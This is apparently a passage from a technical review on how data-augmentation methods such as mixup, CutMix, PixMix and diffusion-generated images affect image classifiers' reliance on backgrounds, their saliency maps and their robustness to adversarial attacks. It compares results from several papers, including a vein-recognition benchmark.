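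Choosing images the classifier gets wrong is different from choosing images it is uncertain about. If a classifier gives a picture of a dog a 99% probability of "cat" and 1% of "dog", the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.06. A search like AdvMix's would favour this picture, while entropy guidance would steer away from it. Deliberate Practice may therefore miss confident mistakes, which are often the most serious. But it is also less likely to pick a picture of a cat mislabelled "dog", since the classifier would be confident about that too.

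Guidance made synthetic data much more efficient. On ImageNet, 640,000 guided images gave higher accuracy than 13 million unguided ones. In a longer run with 9.1 million images, a vision transformer reached 55.1% accuracy on real validation photographs, while the same type of network trained on 1.3 million real photographs reached 82.6%. The synthetic-data network did better on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other unusual renditions of objects, scoring 57.2% against the real-data network's 44.6%. It did much worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photographs, scoring 13.4% against 29.4%.

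Too much guidance lowered accuracy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues saw the same pattern when they generated a large pool of images and kept only those with the highest entropy. They suggested that extreme selection picks harmful outliers. Guided generation took 1.82 times as long per image as ordinary sampling, but needed about a fifth of the computation of generating and filtering a large pool.

Their results also support searching against the current classifier instead of choosing difficult images once at the start. Many of the images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set would have been easier for it earlier in training. For the class "school bus", the first difficult images had unusual colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. The main experiments measured accuracy on real images from several collections and did not include a norm-bounded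 attack.

Other diffusion methods use the classifier to decide which images to alter. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes TADA, which generates variants of examples that the classifier learns slowly; Diffusion Curriculum, which controls the order in which synthetic and real images enter training; and GenMix, which combines prompted edits with image and fractal mixing. For image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that should help train the network.

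*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) warns that generated images often contain artefacts and differ systematically from real photographs, so training on them indiscriminately can reduce accuracy. A search for difficult images could make this worse by selecting images for their artefacts, which may confuse the classifier as much as an unusual viewpoint does.

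Much of the work on diffusion models and misclassified images is about attacking classifiers rather than training them. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack, which converts a picture into a diffusion model's latent code and changes that code to raise the classifier's loss. This method closely resembles AdvMix's search. *TRAIL* (2025) adjusts the diffusion model's weights, as AdA does with an image-to-image network, and penalizes moving away from the original picture. *NatADiff* (2025) aims for errors that look like natural ones and compares its images with ImageNet-A. A defender could train on images from any of these attacks, but generating each image requires many passes through a large model.

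Against norm-bounded attacks, diffusion models have mostly supplemented adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to supply extra images and features, and notes that competitive models on RobustBench still depend on adversarial training for their robustness.

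## What a classifier relies on after training on mixed images

If nearly all the cow pictures in a training set show grass behind the cow, a network can lower its loss by using grass to predict "cow". If a program pastes each animal onto a randomly chosen background, grass appears equally often with every class, so it no longer helps the network predict the label. AdvMix applied the same principle by recolouring digits so that colour stopped predicting the class.

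Training on mixed images should teach a classifier to ignore only the content that the mixing makes uninformative about the label. When PixMix lays a fractal over a photo of a cow on grass, it covers the cow and the grass together. The network should learn to ignore the fractal, but the grass still predicts "cow". To stop a network from using backgrounds, the training images have to break the link between background and label.

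### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They cut out each object with a segmentation program and pasted it onto a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order. To get clean backgrounds, they removed the object from other pictures and filled the gap with repeated strips of its surroundings.

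Backgrounds alone were quite informative. Networks trained only on images with the objects removed classified about 40% to 50% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy, in per cent, for several kinds of training and test images.

| Training images | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Next-class background | Background only |
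|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 48.77 | 40.54 |
| Same-class background | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 45.41 | 41.58 |
| Random-class background | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | 71.09 | 14.62 |
| Next-class background | 52.32 | 48.49 | 53.28 | 78.07 | 8.22 |
| Original, about four times as many | 96.32 | 89.90 | 75.60 | 71.21 | 43.60 |

The ordinary network lost 20 points of accuracy when backgrounds came from random classes instead of the correct one. Training on random backgrounds removed this gap, and accuracy on backgrounds alone fell almost to the level of guessing. The network trained on next-class backgrounds also saw mismatched backgrounds, but the mismatch followed a rule, and the network learned it. Its accuracy was 78% when the test images followed the same rule and only 48% when backgrounds matched their objects. Training on mismatched backgrounds therefore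 made networks ignore the background only when it carried no information about the label.

Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original images from 85.95% to 73.23%. Most of the drop probably comes from the cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and imperfect outlines, rather than from the loss of useful context. Same-class backgrounds preserved most of that context, and training on them still gave only 75.01%.

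A classifier can have a small accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds without being very accurate. A network trained on about four times as many ordinary images lost 14 points when backgrounds became random, but its 75.60% accuracy on random backgrounds was still higher than the 71.53% of the network trained on them. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that more accurate standard ImageNet networks were better at using backgrounds, yet lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

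Carefully chosen backgrounds can mislead a classifier more often than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. A single insect background could fool the classifier on up to 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks did not shrink the accuracy gap between images with matching backgrounds and images with random ones. A classifier can learn to resist small pixel changes and still depend on the background, so improvement in one kind of robustness is poor evidence of improvement in the other.

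### Localisation with CutMix

CutMix hides part of an object and labels the mixture as though the rest were still recognisable. This should teach the network to use the whole object instead of one distinctive part, such as a dog's head. Yun and colleagues tested this by measuring how well networks trained only on class labels could locate objects.

They used class activation maps, which split the score for a class into contributions from different places in the picture:

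M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the response of the k-th pattern detector in the last convolutional layer at position (i, j), and wₖ is that detector's weight in the class score. A program enlarges the map to the size of the picture and draws a box around the bright region. The table gives localisation accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet and on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. VGG-GAP is an older type of network.

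| Training method | Birds, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Birds, VGG-GAP | ImageNet, VGG-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.41 | 46.30 | 37.12 | 42.73 |
| mixup | 49.30 | 45.84 | 41.73 | 42.54 |
| Cutout | 52.78 | 46.69 | 44.83 | 43.13 |
| CutMix | 54.81 | 47.25 | 52.53 | 43.45 |

On bird images, CutMix improved localisation considerably with both networks. With the ResNet-50, Cutout, which only blanks out squares, achieved over half of that gain, so much of the benefit may come from hiding parts of the object, regardless of what replaces them. On ImageNet, the localisation gains were below one point. Better classification alone could account for them, because this kind of test usually counts a box as correct only if the network also names the right class, and CutMix raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

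Object detection results give some support that doesn't depend on activation maps. Yun and colleagues used their ImageNet networks to initialize Faster R-CNN, a system that finds and names objects. On the Pascal VOC dataset, its mean average precision was 76.7 with the CutMix network, 75.6 with the ordinary network and 73.9 with the mixup network. Mixup had also improved ImageNet classification, so higher clean accuracy does not explain the ranking.

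### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map can reveal a gross error, such as a network responding to the grass instead of the cow, but it is too coarse to show much about which features of the cow the network uses. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, each covering about 32 by 32 pixels. A bright spot on the cow's head could mean that the network responds to the ears, the texture of the coat, or a pattern too faint for a person to see.

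Different maps can also suggest opposite conclusions. Yun and colleagues concluded from example pictures that mixup makes a classifier concentrate on small regions, while CutMix makes it use more of the object. *FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020) instead added up the values of Grad-CAM maps, a more general version of class activation maps that obtains its weights from gradients, over the CIFAR-10 test set. The average total was 146 for ordinary training, 162 for mixup and 131 for CutMix, so by this measure mixup-trained networks drew on more of the image and CutMix-trained ones on less. The datasets and networks differed, and a total depends on both the size and the brightness of the highlighted area, so neither result settles which method spreads a network's attention more widely.

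Uddin and colleagues also used activation maps to argue that SaliencyMix makes a network focus on the target object more precisely than other methods do. A few selected maps are weak evidence for such a general claim.

Changing an image and measuring how the classifier's answers change gives more convincing evidence of what it relies on. When Yun and colleagues blanked out the centre or the border of ImageNet images, networks trained with CutMix or Cutout made far fewer errors than the ordinary network, while mixup helped only slightly. CutMix achieved this even though its training images contain no blanked-out regions. The choice of replacement also matters, because a black background is itself unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) controls for this by placing cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise with natural-looking broad patterns. If accuracy changes in the same way on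 all three, the colour of the background is unlikely to be the cause.

### Forcing the network to look elsewhere

*Playing to distraction* (Morales, Talavera and Remeseiro, 2020) uses saliency maps to choose which parts of a training image to hide. For a quarter of the training batches, the method computes a Grad-CAM map of each image with the current network and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. It then blacks out every pixel whose map value is above 0.85 and trains on the result with the original label. The other batches stay intact, so the network can still use the hidden regions, but it should also learn to recognise the object without them. The method mixes in no second image, so it is closer to a targeted form of Cutout than to PixMix.

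On Stanford Cars, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1%, and on a set of 100 aircraft types it rose from 73.1% to 74.9%. Filling the hidden regions with random values instead gave 86.0% and 73.9%. Training on the cars took about 50% longer because each pass was slower and the network needed more passes.

The evidence for robustness is weaker. Morales and colleagues trained networks to recognise food-related places in pictures from wearable cameras, then erased random parts of the test images. Accuracy was 60% with their method and 59% without it, a smaller difference than the variation of about two points between repeated runs. They did not test an adversarial attack. The new heat maps covered larger areas, but that might be expected from a method that trains on images with the highlighted regions removed.

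Training a network to use more of the picture can also conflict with training it to ignore the background. If the program hides the most distinctive part of a car, the network may learn from the rest of the car or from the road, because nothing in the method directs it to the car. On the food pictures, accuracy for "food court" fell from 53% to 43%, and Morales and colleagues suggest that the additional regions may act as noise in scenes full of background detail.

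### Features that people cannot see

Even a network that looks only at the object can fail under a tiny perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed this to non-robust features and gave them an exact definition. Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

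E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make this second average negative. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, fragile or not.

To separate the two kinds, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. To make an image labeled "cat", for example, a program started with an unrelated picture, such as a ship, and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of a trained network responded as it did to a picture of a cat. Properties that the trained network doesn't use should still come from the ship, so across the dataset they should be unrelated to the label. The researchers made one set with an adversarially trained network and another with an ordinary one, then trained a new classifier on each set without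 any attacks.

The table gives the resulting classifiers' accuracy (%) on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. The attack is PGD with L2 limits of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Clean | PGD, L2 0.25 | PGD, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
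| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Both new datasets resemble label-keeping mixing, since each image combines a labelled picture with an unrelated one and keeps the first label. Classifiers trained on them differ by only two points in clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy at a limit of 0.25 is 48.2% for one dataset and 0.8% for the other. Robustness depends on which features the unrelated image replaces. Here an adversarially trained network determined those features, so the method transfers robustness gained through earlier adversarial training. Mixing in a fractal provides no such guidance about which features to replace.

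Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Guessing would get 10% of normal test images right, but a new network trained on the relabelled images got 63.3% right when the new labels were random and 43.7% when each class was always changed to the next one.

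One objection is that the perturbations might also carry traces of robust features. Gabriel Goh found that these traces could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. They cannot explain the 43.7%, because in that dataset a classifier that relied on the visible object would consistently choose the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran's objection limits the conclusion more. He constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify normal images, so non-robust features are not the only source of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accept this.

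If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a saliency map that highlights only sensible-looking object parts leaves out something the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that push explanations towards human expectations can hide such patterns.

### Adding images with mostly robust features

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, asked whether it would help to include some images built from the robust network in the training data. They filled a fixed share of each training batch with these images and the rest with normal CIFAR-10 pictures, without blending pixels between images.

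As the share of robust images rose from 0% to 100%, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy increased under PGD with L2 limits of 0.25 and 0.5 and with small L-infinity limits. The first 10% brought a clear gain. Clean accuracy fell much less when some normal images remained. It was 94.84% with no robust images, about four points lower with 90%, and 84.75% with 100%. A ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 showed similar trends, although the robust images came from a ResNet-50. There was no protection at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and Wang and Horne note that the method protected less well than the best defences.

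Robustness to small pixel changes didn't extend to rotations either. Under a search over rotations of up to 10 degrees, the ordinary ResNet-50 had 80.97% accuracy and the one trained only on robust images had 67.78%. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this difference, since the ordinary network kept 85% of its correct answers under the search and the other kept 80%.

### Why ignoring a distractor need not bring robustness

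A small calculation can make the gap between distractors and attacks concrete. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose a classifier can use two features, each a weighted sum of pixel values. For each feature, the gap is the difference between the averages of two classes, and the spread is the typical variation within a class. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap divided by the spread. Now blend every image with a distractor, at a weight of 0.7 for the image and 0.3 for the distractor. The ratio becomes

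0.7 · gap / √( (0.7 · spread)² + (0.3 · distractor spread)² )

| Feature | Gap | Spread | Distractor spread | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 5 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tiny | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The new ratio is 7 / √(3.5² + 6²) = 1.0 for the large feature and 0.7 / √(0.35² + 0.15²) = 1.8 for the tiny one. The distractor's strong broad patterns obscure the large feature but barely disturb the tiny one, so the feature that is easiest to attack keeps the higher ratio.

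Training then shifts the classifier towards the tiny feature. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier weights each by its gap divided by the square of its spread. The tiny feature's contribution to the difference between the class scores rises from half before mixing to 77% after training on the blends. If the two features also correspond to perpendicular directions in pixel space, the L2 distance from an average image to the decision boundary falls from 1.0 to 0.65. This makes the classifier easier to attack, even though it handles distractors as well as any linear classifier can.

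The result depends on the assumed distractor. With these gaps and spreads, the tiny feature survives better only if the distractor's spread along it is below 2. At a spread of 5, the tiny feature's ratio would drop to 0.45 and the classifier would rely on the large feature instead. Noise whose strength falls with spatial frequency, like the noise backgrounds in *How Far Is Too Far?*, resembles the case in the table because it varies mostly in broad patterns. Noise of equal strength at all frequencies is different, and Ilyas and colleagues expect added noise to harm non-robust features most. The feature visualisations in PixMix may also disturb fragile features, which would fit their better results under PGD.

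The calculation leaves out much of what happens in real training. A real network learns its own features, and it may recognise a fractal by its shape and discount it instead of treating it as random noise. PixMix leaves some training images unmixed, and CutMix replaces regions without blending them, so features inside each region stay intact. Methods that mix labels also change the training target.

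Measurements of what networks learn only partly agree with the model. Harris and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and reconstruct them, on normal and mixed CIFAR-10 images. The estimated amount of information the codes kept about normal test images was 78.1 for ordinary training, 70.4 for mixup and 83.2 for CutMix. This fits the idea that blending obscures some features while pasting preserves them. But the measure doesn't separate broad features from fine ones, and autoencoders learn without labels, so it can't confirm that the fragile features survive.

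On corrupted ImageNet images, PixMix helped far more against Gaussian noise than against frosted-glass blur, which removes fine detail. This is evidence against applying the model to PixMix without changes, because a classifier that had moved towards fine, fragile detail should do worse when Gaussian noise covers that detail.

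## Tests against attacks that were absent from training

Several early papers on label-mixing reported that their networks resisted adversarial examples although they had not been trained on any. Most of these claims relied on tests with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. Attacks with more steps remove much of the advantage, and in some experiments they reverse it.

### Early results with one-step attacks

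*mixup* tested ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet against two attacks, FGSM and I-FGSM, which could change each pixel value by at most 4, presumably on the 0–255 scale. I-FGSM takes ten equal steps within this limit and recomputes the gradient after each one, much like PGD without a random start.

Each attack came in a white-box and a black-box form. A white-box attacker computes gradients from the network under attack. A black-box attacker has no access to that network, so it prepares the images on another one, here a separate ResNet-101 with ordinary training, and relies on them fooling the target too. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

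| Attack, L-infinity limit 4/255 | Ordinary training | mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 9.3 | 24.8 |
| White-box I-FGSM, 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Black-box FGSM | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Black-box I-FGSM, 10 steps | 42.7 | 59.1 |

*mixup* describes its network as 2.7 times more robust under white-box FGSM, which is the ratio of 24.8 to 9.3. An attack that took ten smaller steps within the same limit removed almost all of that gain. When an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes, the mixup network did worse than the ordinary one under this attack, with 4.2% against 6.6%. The paper acknowledges that neither network withstands the ten-step attack.

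The black-box gains remain with the extra steps, but they may reflect differences between the networks. The adversarial images came from a network with the same architecture and kind of training as the ordinary target, so those two networks probably share many weaknesses. A mixup-trained network may classify some of the images correctly only because it makes different mistakes. Images prepared on a second mixup-trained network might fool it more often, but the experiment did not test this.

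Later papers reported larger gains under FGSM. Yun and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with full access to their gradients. Robust accuracy was 8.2% for ordinary training, 11.5% for Cutout, 24.4% for mixup and 31.0% for CutMix. Their results table gives no perturbation size, so the figures are useful mainly for ranking these four networks. Uddin and colleagues claim that SaliencyMix raises accuracy on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images by 1.96%, but they don't give the attack or perturbation size alongside this figure. The robustness claim for AdAutoMix, at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and the comparison of S²-FracMix with other mixup methods also relied on FGSM.

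In the CutMix experiment, blending labels may have added protection against FGSM beyond what hiding part of an object provides. Cutout hides part of the picture, as CutMix does, but keeps the original label, and it gained only 3.3 points. The two methods that blend labels gained 16.2 and 22.8 points.

### How a single step can miss a nearby error

Gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look robust, is easiest to see along a single line. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is right as long as m is positive. Suppose that m changes as follows along the direction that FGSM chooses, where t is the fraction of the permitted step:

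m(t) = 1 − 5t + 5t²

The numbers are invented for illustration. At t = 0 the slope is −5, so the gradient correctly indicates that m falls in this direction. FGSM takes the whole step to t = 1, where m is 1 again and the classifier is still right, so it misses the error in between. An attack with steps of one quarter reaches m = 0.06 at t = 0.25 and finds the error at t = 0.5, where m = −0.25.

Training on softened labels could produce such curves. As with mixup's blended labels, the loss on a label of (0.9, 0.1) rises if the network becomes too confident. It is lowest when the score is log 9, or about 2.2. A network can meet this target with a score that is almost constant close to each training image but drops steeply a little further away.

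On such a flat spot the gradient is small, and minor details of the network determine the signs of its components. FGSM uses only these signs and takes a full-size step however small the gradient is, so it may move in an almost arbitrary direction. PGD can leave the flat spot after a few steps, or start outside it, and then follow the steeper slope to the error. The softened label therefore weakens FGSM without moving the error further from the image.

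Mixup is meant to make the network's output change nearly linearly. FGSM's single full step is the worst-case attack on a linear classifier, so if the output had been nearly linear around each ImageNet picture, ten small steps would have done about as much damage as one full step. Instead, accuracy was 24.8% after the full step and 0.4% after the ten small ones, so any linearity mixup produced did not extend to the directions the attack used.

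Several checks can reveal masking, and all of them follow from what a working attack should be able to do:

- More steps and more random starts should not leave accuracy higher than FGSM does. A tester should add steps until accuracy stops falling.
- A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box attack of the same size, since its attacker knows more.
- Accuracy should fall as the limit grows. At an L-infinity limit of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a network that still beats guessing there has defeated the search and not the threat.
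- A search that uses only output scores, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, should not find many errors that the gradient attack missed.

The mixup network behaves normally on the checks that the published figures allow. The ten-step attack did more damage than FGSM, and white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones. An attacker who recomputed the network's gradients a few times could use them to find errors on nearly every image, so the FGSM figure is not a good measure of robustness.

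### What remains without flips and crops

Most training recipes already include simple alterations such as mirroring and cropping, which makes it hard to tell what a mixing method contributes to robustness. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They note that earlier studies always combined the new methods with these classical augmentations and mostly altered a fixed share of the training images.

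They tested five methods: mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, and replacing training images with diffusion-generated images of the same class. They ran each method at ten probabilities of altering a training image, from 0.1 to 1. They also ran each method together with classical augmentation, a random combination of cropping, mirroring, rotation, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation of up to 25%. In those runs, they applied classical augmentation with a probability of 0.5.

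Every network was a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the results are averages over three runs. The diffusion images were available only for CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 100 steps, each a fifth of the perturbation limit. The main results use an L2 limit of 0.1 and an L-infinity limit of 1/255. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose these limits as just large enough to show differences between the networks.

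They report robust accuracy in plots and summarise the trends in words and arrows. The table restates their summary. All changes are relative to a network trained without augmentation.

| Method | Robust accuracy, method alone | Robust accuracy, with classical augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No other method | Baseline | Much higher |
| mixup | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Manifold Mixup | Much lower | Slightly higher |
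| CutMix | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Cutout | Slightly lower | Much higher |
| Diffusion images | About the same | Slightly higher |

None of the four mixing and cutting methods improved robustness on its own. The three that blend labels reduced it most, and the reduction grew as they altered a larger share of the training images. CutMix and Manifold Mixup also raised clean accuracy considerably, so a researcher who measured only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. With Cutout, the share of images altered made little difference.

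In the summary by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, classical augmentation alone greatly improved robustness, and combining it with mixup, Manifold Mixup or CutMix brought a smaller improvement than using it alone. They conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation, but the benefit could come entirely from the flips, crops and colour changes, with mixing reducing it. The comparison is not exact, because the combined runs applied classical augmentation to only half of the images. However, when classical augmentation was used alone, changing the probability of applying it had little effect, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

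This would also explain why mixup could look beneficial in a paper that compared it with weakly augmented training under FGSM, but slightly harmful in the PixMix comparison under PGD at 2/255.

All the networks had low robustness in absolute terms. In the CIFAR-10 plots, errors under the L2 attack at 0.1 range from roughly 50% to more than 90%. At an L2 limit of 0.5 or an L-infinity limit of 4/255, every network misclassified about 98% or more of the images, and at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, all plotted errors exceed 99.7%. The "much higher" robustness of classical augmentation holds only against perturbations far smaller than those researchers use to test adversarial training.

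#### Roughness

To find out why some methods made networks easier to attack, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured how irregular the classifier's decisions are around each test image. They draw n random points zᵢⱼ at a fixed distance from each of s test images xᵢ and count how often the predicted class changes:

roughness = (1/s) · Σᵢ (1/n) · Σⱼ 1[ f(xᵢ) ≠ f(zᵢⱼ) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. The points all lie on the surface of a ball around the image because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the inner 99% of the radius contains only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

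Roughness correlated strongly with errors under PGD. Methods that made networks vulnerable, such as mixup, also made the networks' decisions rougher. These methods were more sensitive to the augmentation probability, which hardly affected roughness with classical augmentation.

The correlation is useful, but measuring roughness is not a substitute for running an attack. Roughness is the average share of points within the ball that change the prediction, although Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues present it as an approximation of the chance that at least one point does. If one point in a thousand around every image causes an error, roughness is 0.001, yet an attacker who can find that point succeeds on every image. The volume argument justifies sampling on the surface, but the samples still estimate an average rather than the worst case.

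In the main plots for CIFAR-10, random points changed the prediction about 0.3% to 1% of the time, while PGD fooled the networks on half of the images or more. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found this difference between random and chosen directions when they compared noise with FGSM.

#### Similarity to non-robust images

The other measure, which Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues call spuriousness, uses two CIFAR-10 training sets that Ilyas and colleagues built, one from a robust network and one from an ordinary network. The test passes 10,000 images from each set and 10,000 augmented images through a pretrained VGG network, then compresses each image's 124,928 responses to 100 numbers. If an augmented image's nearest neighbour comes from the set built with the ordinary network, the augmented image counts as close to non-robust features.

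The table gives the share of augmented images, in per cent, whose nearest neighbour was in each set.

| Augmentation | Other augmented images | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 77.8 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Cutout | 61.8 | 10.0 | 28.2 |
| Diffusion images | 43.4 | 17.7 | 38.8 |
| mixup | 27.5 | 19.7 | 52.8 |
| CutMix | 16.2 | 30.1 | 53.7 |
| Classical and CutMix | 70.1 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
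| Classical and mixup | 85.9 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Classical and Cutout | 92.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

Used alone, mixup and CutMix produce the images closest to the non-robust set and the most vulnerable networks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues consider this closeness a possible cause of the vulnerability, but CutMix images are also the closest to the robust set. Mixup and CutMix differ most clearly from the other methods in that their images seldom resemble one another, so an image's nearest neighbour must come from elsewhere.

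The order changes when neighbours that are other augmented images are excluded. Of the remaining neighbours, 74% come from the non-robust set for Cutout, 73% for mixup, 64% for CutMix and 60% for classical augmentation. Cutout now ranks highest, although it harmed robustness far less than CutMix did. Closeness to the non-robust set does not match the results well for the combined methods either. Images with classical augmentation and mixup are further from that set than images with classical augmentation alone, yet networks trained on the combination gained less robustness.

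The measure may also be unsuitable because it compares pictures using a fixed VGG network, whereas robustness depends on which features the newly trained classifier learns from them. The roughness results are stronger evidence because they come from the trained classifiers.

The study also covers only one network architecture and small perturbations, and it uses PGD without the other attacks in AutoAttack. A stronger attack might change the networks' ranking by lowering the accuracy of some more than others. Mixup, CutMix and Manifold Mixup hurt when used alone on both datasets and under both distance measures, so this finding is probably not an accident of one setting.

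### Vein recognition: better accuracy, weaker defence

A more recent test covers vein recognition, which identifies a person from the pattern of blood vessels in a palm or finger, seen in near-infrared light. Attackers have an obvious motive to fool such systems. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 augmentation methods on five vein datasets and seven types of network, with every network trained from scratch.

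Their attack tests on TJU600, a palm dataset of 12,000 images from 300 people, use an L-infinity limit of 0.2/255. PGD takes ten steps of 0.05/255. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of a ResNet-18 trained with some of the methods. Label smoothing gives the labelled class slightly less than full probability and spreads the rest over the other classes, without altering the image.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
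|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 40.93 | 30.45 |
| mixup | 93.90 | 18.80 | 4.87 |
| PuzzleMix | 95.25 | 30.75 | 6.70 |
| CutMix | 92.97 | 51.53 | 28.13 |
| SaliencyMix | 92.80 | 51.47 | 29.93 |
| ResizeMix | 92.85 | 48.25 | 22.13 |
| Mirroring | 79.50 | 19.42 | 9.85 |
| Cutout | 87.38 | 32.80 | 16.05 |
| Random noise | 85.17 | 53.98 | 49.55 |
| Label smoothing | 94.88 | 75.18 | 70.37 |

Mixup raised the network's accuracy on clean images by more than eight points and on mildly corrupted images from 76.99% to 88.72%, but it cut its accuracy under PGD from 30.45% to 4.87%.

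CutMix, SaliencyMix, ResizeMix, FMix and GridMix, which all paste regions of one image into another, beat ordinary training under FGSM but fell below it under PGD. CutMix's lead under FGSM was more than ten points. This PGD test does not support calling any of the five a defence, so FGSM results alone are poor evidence of robustness.

#### How general the drop is

The loss from mixup depends on the network. This table gives accuracy in per cent on TJU600 under the same PGD attack.

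| Network | Ordinary training | mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.45 | 4.87 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.68 | 12.33 |
| AMPVNet | 15.93 | 3.45 |
| StarLKNet-S | 6.73 | 7.22 |
| Vision transformer, small | 0.48 | 5.23 |
| FVRASNet | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Swin Transformer, tiny | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Accuracy fell sharply on the three networks that had some robustness to begin with. It rose on the other four, but only the small vision transformer gained more than one point, and on two of those four the attack fooled both versions almost every time. The headline figure of 4.87% is therefore typical of the more robust networks, not of all seven.

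The perturbations are also unusually small. Their limit of 0.2/255 is 40 times smaller than the usual 8/255 and a fifth of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so rounding the altered image to whole levels would normally erase the attack. An attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the network, which isn't possible by holding a hand in front of a scanner. The experiment still shows how little an image has to change before the network misclassifies it, but it is weak evidence about attacks on a working vein scanner.

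#### An explanation that the results do not support

Li and colleagues attribute mixup's weakness to its soft labels, which they say blur the boundaries between classes and give gradient attacks more to exploit. The benchmark compares whole methods, so it does not separate the effect of soft labels from that of blended pixels. Label smoothing is a counterexample, since it also uses soft labels but had the highest accuracy under both attacks on this network.

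The difference between the two methods may arise because label smoothing applies soft labels to real pictures, while mixup applies them to blends. A direct test would be to train one network on blended pictures labeled with the class of the more heavily weighted image, another on real pictures with softened labels, and a third with both changes. Li and colleagues combined mixup with label smoothing, which raised clean accuracy on TJU600 to 96.37%, but their table of combined methods reports only recognition performance, without any attacks.

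The 70.37% for label smoothing may also overstate its robustness. FGSM and PGD both depend on the network's gradients, so they could miss adversarial examples if the network's scores are constant around the training images. The small difference between the two attacks, 75.18% against 70.37%, does not rule this out, since ten steps of 0.05/255 from a flat region may still end in a flat region. An attack that uses only output scores would help to test this, as would a larger perturbation limit, because a margin that withstands 0.2/255 could be too small at 1/255.

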